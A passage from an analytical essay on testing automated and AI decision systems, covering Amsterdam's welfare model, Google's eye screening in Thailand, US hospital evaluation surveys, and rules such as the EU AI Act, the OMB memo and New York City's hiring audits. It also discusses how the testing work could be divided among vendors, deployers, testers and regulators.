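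To correct the bias, the city changed the weight of each past case according to the applicant's nationality and retrained the model. It then used the new version on live applications in 2023. The table combines Lighthouse's results with those in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

| Who or what chose the applications | Wrong flags by nationality | Wrong flags by sex |
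|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More likely for Dutch people | More likely for women |
| Original model, before the pilot | 30% more likely for non-Dutch people | 14% more likely for men |
| Retrained model, before the pilot | About equal | Still more likely for men |
| Retrained model, live pilot | More likely for Dutch people | 22% more likely for women |

The pilot disappointed in other ways too. Before it began, the city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the model was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate and that fewer people would face needless checks. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved one. One likely reason is that more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation,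 whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have noticed this mismatch before the pilot and raised the score needed for a flag. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. On bias, the two accounts may be compatible, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the gap would be about 22%, but chance alone would produce one at least as large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. The disagreement about performance is harder to settle. Lighthouse reports that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the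 same weeks for comparison.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out that the model would discriminate unintentionally. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm.

The pilot was useful in that the city stopped before the model had affected many people. But no test can prove that a system never discriminates, and caseworkers couldn't meet that standard either. The city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It would have been more useful to test whether the model was less biased than the caseworkers by a margin agreed in advance, which would have required a larger pilot with a comparison group.

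In March 2022, the Participation Council, which included benefit recipients, told the city to stop the project, arguing that the model was out of proportion to the small amount of fraud. The city removed some variables, including age, and continued. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that correcting the bias for one large group could leave unfairness toward narrower groups undetected. Lighthouse later found a problem of this sort, which the city had not tested for. Full-time parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction had widened the gap.

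### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In Thailand, nurses would photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist, whose results could take up to ten weeks. Google built a tool to give a result in ten minutes. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the tool was 90% accurate in the laboratory. Google's researchers had also tested an algorithm on more than 25,000 images from Thailand's national screening program, but only on images clear enough to grade.

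Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics and found that the model needed better images than the clinics could reliably produce. It rejected more than a fifth of them, TechRecipe reported. Rejecting a blurred photo is safer than guessing, but the patient may then need to see a specialist somewhere else. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* describes poor lighting and slow connections, and reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the burden of referrals.

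A rough calculation shows how much the photos mattered. Suppose 100 patients come for screening and ten have the disease. The tool rejects 20 patients' photos, at the same rate for those with and without the disease, and correctly classifies 90% of the rest. If the clinic refers everyone with a rejected photo or a positive result, it refers about 34 people, 20 of them only because of the photo. Raising the model's accuracy to 95% would reduce referrals to about 31, while halving the number of rejected photos would reduce them to about 26.

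The model's accuracy held up in live use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. Specialists rechecked every image, and the system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened the patient's vision. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons including disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. A 2022 commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, described the problems with connections, cameras and operators as still unsolved. The laboratory test had correctly predicted the model's accuracy, but it could not show whether a nurse in a poorly lit room could use the tool.

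### Why the earlier tests did not help

The remedy depends on how the testing failed. Robodebt belongs in this comparison because its officials had a clear legal warning before launch.

| What went wrong | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran a test | HMRC did not test its 14-page letter | Asking ten parents to complete it |
| The test measured the wrong thing | Google measured accuracy on images clear enough to grade | Taking photos in a few clinics and counting the rejections |
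| A later change made the test out of date | HMRC tested suspensions with a payroll check, then dropped the check | Repeating the pilot on 100 claimants |
| Nobody heeded the warning | Robodebt officials went ahead after learning that the plan needed new legislation | A rule, fixed in advance, that such a warning stops the launch |

Some failures fit more than one row. HMRC's pilot recorded how many eligible people had lost their payments, so in a sense it measured the right thing. But HMRC had set no limit on that number, so 39% did not look like a reason to stop. New Zealand's ministry had forecast how many people would report changes, but it would have had to try the form on a few hundred recipients to check that forecast.

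Out-of-date tests may be the easiest of these problems to overlook, because the organization has a real result to cite. The cross-government board that approved HMRC's rollout had seen good pilot figures. HMRC did not tell the board that the payroll check was being removed, and no rule clearly required it to. The board now asks organizations every year to declare such changes.

### Hindsight

Once a failure is known, it is easy to name the test that would have found it. In the spring of 2025, HMRC had dozens of possible problems to test for, from the quality of its letters to the capacity of its phone lines, and it might not have chosen the right one. If it had, the result might have been ambiguous, as Amsterdam's was, and even a clear result might not have changed anything.

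Collections of failures also make tests look better than they are. Auditors and journalists investigate launches that go badly, while those that go well rarely get a detailed account. Suppose 20 of 100 launches go badly. A test gives a warning before 15 of them, but also before 40 of the 80 launches that go well. Someone who studied only the failures would conclude that the test predicts 75% of them. But only 27% of the launches with a warning go badly, compared with 20% of all launches. An organization that acted on the warnings could waste a lot of money fixing or abandoning systems that would have worked.

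To find out how well tests predict results, researchers would need to compare the two for each system, including systems that succeeded. None of these cases offers a clean comparison. Amsterdam retrained its model between the first test and the pilot, and HMRC changed its process in three ways. The study that planted old mammograms in a hospital's normal work found a large gap between simulated and real review, but it is one study with few radiologists. These examples do not come from a systematic search for studies that compare silent with live trials, or simulated with real review, so they cannot show how many such studies exist.

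An organization could produce this evidence with little effort by recording what its tests predict, such as the number of flags, the share that are wrong and the weekly hours of review, and publishing those predictions beside the live results. HMRC is well placed to do this because it raised its limit to 100 new enquiries a week in April 2026 and plans to raise it further. If it publishes the share of eligible families at each stage, others can see whether the small, closely checked start predicted what happened at full scale.

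## Who should run the tests?

HMRC ran its own pilot, chose what to measure and decided what to tell the board that approved the rollout. The board could not object to dropping the payroll check because it did not know about the change. Whoever runs a test usually controls who sees the results, so the choice of tester affects whether a warning reaches someone who can act on it.

### Vendors

A vendor knows what data it used to build a model and where earlier versions failed. It can also spread the cost of a test over many customers. If 50 state agencies bought the income-checking model in the earlier example and each spent $16,000 on silent trials, they would spend $800,000 in total, partly to find the same problem with cropped pay stubs. A vendor that learns of a fault at one agency can correct it at the other 49.

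But a vendor cannot test conditions it doesn't control. The first Epic sepsis model did much better in some outside tests than in others, so an average would have misled many hospitals. A vendor also cannot measure from its own offices how many wrong flags reviewers catch when their supervisors rank them by speed. And it has a commercial interest in good results. In the Workday case, a judge let the company withhold its bias tests.

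### Deployers, and what US hospitals do

Only the deployer can watch its reviewers under their normal workload, give them more time, rewrite its letters or change what happens when a deadline passes. But by the time it tests a system, it has often signed a contract and promised savings, so the people who run the test should not report to the manager whose budget depends on the launch.

Many deployers also lack the skills or the data. The best figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal report on a survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI (models that classify patients or give them risk scores) within their electronic records. The table shows how many of those hospitals evaluated their models.

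| Type of evaluation | At least some models | All or most models | Hospital did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Most hospitals that did not report any evaluation answered "don't know", and hardly any said they did none. This is worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and those that test carefully may have been more willing to answer.

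A *Health Affairs* study of 2023 data found lower rates. According to Healthcare Dive, the study found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested their accuracy on local data and 44% had tested for bias. The federal report gave similar shares (63% and 44%) for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models in 2023, so the two analyses may have counted differently.

Hospitals with high operating margins, members of hospital systems and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test their models locally. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports the researchers' explanation that building and evaluating a model take similar skills. But 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got models from their records vendor. A hospital that buys a model because it has no data scientists will also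 struggle to test it.

Small, rural and independent hospitals also lag in adopting predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of hospitals in a health system. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that this technology gap can become a gap in care. Requiring every hospital to run its own full evaluation could widen the technology gap, because some hospitals would give up useful software.

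Even with skilled staff, a small hospital may have too few patients for a useful test. If it treats 20 sepsis cases a year and the model detects 12, the true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Twenty similar hospitals that pooled their cases could estimate their average detection rate to within about five percentage points, though a problem at one hospital might not show up in the average.

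The published survey results also do not show whether hospitals tested how well their staff catch wrong model outputs. A hospital could truthfully report evaluating every model for accuracy and bias without knowing how many errors its clinicians catch.

### Independent testers

The University of Michigan's study of the Epic sepsis model shows how outside testers can help. Because the researchers had access to patient records, they could apply their own definition of sepsis and publish a result that the vendor disputed. But the study appeared three years after the model's release, when many hospitals were already using the model.

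Without that kind of access, an outsider may be able to do little more than send test cases to a system and look at the outputs. That can reveal a faulty model but not a backlog or a confusing appeal letter.

A tester who depends on repeat business from a vendor has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or a group of buyers could reduce this pressure by choosing the tester, fixing the fee beforehand and requiring publication whatever the result. But a tester from outside the organization may not learn that reviewers are skipping a step unless someone who works there mentions it.

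### Regulators

A regulator can demand documents that nobody else can get, compare many organizations and sometimes order one to stop. The Robodebt Royal Commission uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and Britain's National Audit Office worked out how many families HMRC had wrongly cut off. But both investigations came after the harm. An inquiry can also fail if the people it questions are dishonest, as when a senior Australian official misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt.

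Most regulators don't have enough staff to sit beside reviewers in hundreds of offices. They are better placed to set minimum tests, inspect a sample of organizations and publish problems that several of them share.

### Frontline staff and the people affected

Staff and members of the public often notice problems that are missing from the official test plan. In New Zealand, an employee asked about suspended winter payments two days after the payments began. In Amsterdam, benefit recipients on the Participation Council objected before the pilot.

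Caseworkers and claimants cannot run the whole test, because each caseworker sees only some of the cases and each claimant sees only one. Volunteers may find official forms easier than most claimants do, so an organization should recruit people who have struggled with the process and pay them for their time.

Staff have a conflict of interest in a seeded-error exercise, since the results may show that they miss errors. If managers can discipline reviewers for low scores, reviewers may work more slowly than usual during the test, and the results will overstate how many errors they normally catch. An outside tester could keep individual scores private and give managers only the team's results.

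Participants also need some power. Amsterdam may have had good reasons to go ahead despite the council's objections, but a stronger arrangement would require an organization to answer such objections publicly before launch. Staff should also be able to report a serious problem to someone outside their chain of command.

### What current rules require

As of December 2026, none of five major sets of rules and guidance clearly requires an organization to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch.

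| Rule or guidance | Test of the model | Test of the reviewers | Test of the whole workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required of providers, but not until December 2027 or later | No, but deployers must assign competent people | No, but some deployers must assess effects on people's rights |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | Required | "Assessment" of operators, with no method specified | Partly, through an impact assessment |
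| FDA guidance, exempt decision support | No | No | No |
| Joint Commission guidance for hospitals | Recommended, using local data | No, but training is recommended | No |
| Colorado law, from January 2027 | No | No | No |

The EU AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, public benefits and many medical devices. The Act applies to providers (roughly, vendors) that sell in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers must test high-risk systems before sale and design them so that people can oversee them. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before first use, public bodies and some private deployers must also assess how the system will affect people's rights and set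 out how they will handle complaints. Providers of hiring and benefits systems can generally certify their own compliance without an outside assessor.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for uses such as employment and essential services, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

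The same regulation weakened one duty that affects reviewers. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding. But the regulation also makes some testing easier, because deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An employer could use such data to check the results of its whole hiring process, not just the vendor's scores.

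A 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget to US federal agencies sets the requirements that come closest to a workflow test. They apply when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Before launch, the agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. It must also compare the system with its existing process, have someone in the agency who did not develop the system review the assessment, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. People affected must have access to human review and appeal when appropriate.

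An agency could meet these requirements without planting any errors or checking whether its staff can handle the flags. The memo also exempts small, short pilots and excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so it might not cover a federal version of Robodebt or MiDAS. It applies only to federal agencies, which leaves out the state agencies that decide food and unemployment benefits.

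Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from active use.
- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the independent review as unfinished.
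- The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.
- The Justice and Homeland Security departments were among those that had not published updated inventories.

When an agency decides for itself whether a rule applies, someone outside the agency should check a sample of those decisions. Some of them, such as reclassifying an office assistant, may be reasonable.

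The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains an exemption from device regulation that depends partly on whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. The software must be intended to make this review possible, but clinicians don't have to actually do it. A vendor can therefore meet the condition without measuring how often doctors accept wrong advice.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes software that analyzes medical images, so software that reads mammograms is still a device. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says software that estimates cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can be exempt unless it predicts an imminent event.

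Under its new guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency does not define the term, which leaves vendors to make the initial judgment. A day after issuing the guidance, the FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). These changes leave more of the testing to hospitals, including those least able to do it.

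The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends validating tools locally before launch and monitoring them continuously, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary in the medical journal *JAMA*, adds that hospitals should request the vendor's data on bias and train staff for their particular roles.

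In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification program that, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, recognizes hospitals with suitable governance, safeguards and monitoring. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) explains that the program is voluntary and does not evaluate individual products or uses. A certified hospital may have a good process for approving AI, but certification is not evidence that its nurses respond to a particular alert.

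Colorado's 2024 AI law would have imposed broad risk-management duties and required impact assessments, which businesses criticized, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law built around disclosure. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

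The official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists no duty to test. Vendors must give deployers documentation on intended uses, known limitations and human review, and tell them about material updates. But a vendor that has not tested its model may know of few limitations to disclose. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must explain the tool's role in plain language, even if the person does not ask. People can also ask to have wrong data corrected and, after an adverse decision, ask for meaningful human review. These rights could shorten the harm from an error if people use them.

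### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools without an independent *bias audit* from the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor still hires the auditor.

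The audit compares selection rates between groups. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group scoring above the median. The calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, separately and in combination, but not age or disability.

An impact ratio does not measure whether the tool chooses the right people. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 400 of each are qualified, and the tool picks 200 from each group at random. The impact ratio is 1.0, but the tool has rejected about 320 qualified applicants from each group. Comparing median scores can miss discrimination too. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, groups with equal median scores could still be selected at very different rates.

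The law also sets no passing mark. In one of the city's worked examples, a "culture fit" score gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though doing so might violate other discrimination laws. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from many employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The pymetrics results showed that pooled figures can hide disparities in individual jobs.

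Whether an employer needs an audit at all depends on how much human discretion it keeps. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

An employer that rejects applicants early by score alone is covered, even if a person makes the final choice. But if the score and a recruiter's rating each count for half of the decision, the employer is exempt, because neither outweighs the other. The recruiter may have seen the score before giving the rating, and in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who were free to choose for themselves largely reproduced the bias in the recommendations. The exemption is based on the assumption that human judgment is a separate check, which would have to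 be tested.

Employers decide for themselves whether they are exempt, and an exempt employer does not have to publish anything. An applicant who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company uses no tool, is exempt or is breaking the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

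Timko and Schmidt also report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Officials also made little use of their own investigation procedures or the city's technology experts. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison does not show how many other companies should have published one.

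The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

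Inspecting a small random sample of employers would provide better evidence. If the department requested records from 50 randomly chosen employers that use hiring software and found that 20 had broken the rules, it could estimate that between about 26% and 55% of all such employers had broken them. The city would first need a list of these employers, which it could get by requiring them to register, even if they consider themselves exempt.

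### Ways to divide the work

The deployer should usually be responsible for testing the whole workflow, because it controls the staffing, deadlines and appeals. It does not have to do all the work itself. For example, a small hospital could join similar hospitals in a silent trial that the vendor runs and an outside statistician checks. Its own staff could do the hazard analysis, the capacity spreadsheet and the rehearsal, which need local knowledge more than technical skill.

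A large benefits agency can afford its own test team, but someone outside the project should check the results. If the system can stop a person's income or delay urgent treatment, the launch should also require an independent tester's approval. A regulator could choose the tester and pay them from a fee on vendors.

The parties can also divide the work of a single test. In a seeded-error exercise, the vendor could build the software that inserts and removes planted cases, and the deployer could have its reviewers work under normal conditions. An outside tester would choose the errors and keep the answer key, because the vendor might pick errors that are easy to spot, and reviewers might find out about errors their own managers chose.

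None of these arrangements works unless the parties share what they know.

| Who discloses | To whom | What they disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Deployer and tester | Error rates by type of case, failed tests, known weaknesses and planned updates |
| Deployer | Vendor | Errors found in local use and how it has configured the system |
| Deployer | Tester and regulator | Review times, staffing, performance targets, override logs, appeals and changes to the workflow |
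| Tester | Deployer and regulator | Methods, full results, what it could not examine and who paid |
| Regulator | Vendors, deployers and the public | Problems found at more than one organization |
| Deployer | Staff and affected people | What the system does, what the tests found and how to report or appeal an error |

A deployer can test a model without seeing its code, which should address any concern vendors have about exposing trade secrets. When agencies lack access to the code, the OMB memo directs them to query the system and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor test data and get the results back. An agency that shares test data with the vendor should use new cases next time, because the vendor could train its model on the old ones.

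Companies may also fear that plaintiffs will use bad test results against them. A regulator could require companies to disclose certain results, so that they could not keep them secret by having their lawyers run the tests. Without such a rule, a buyer can require disclosure in its contract, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.
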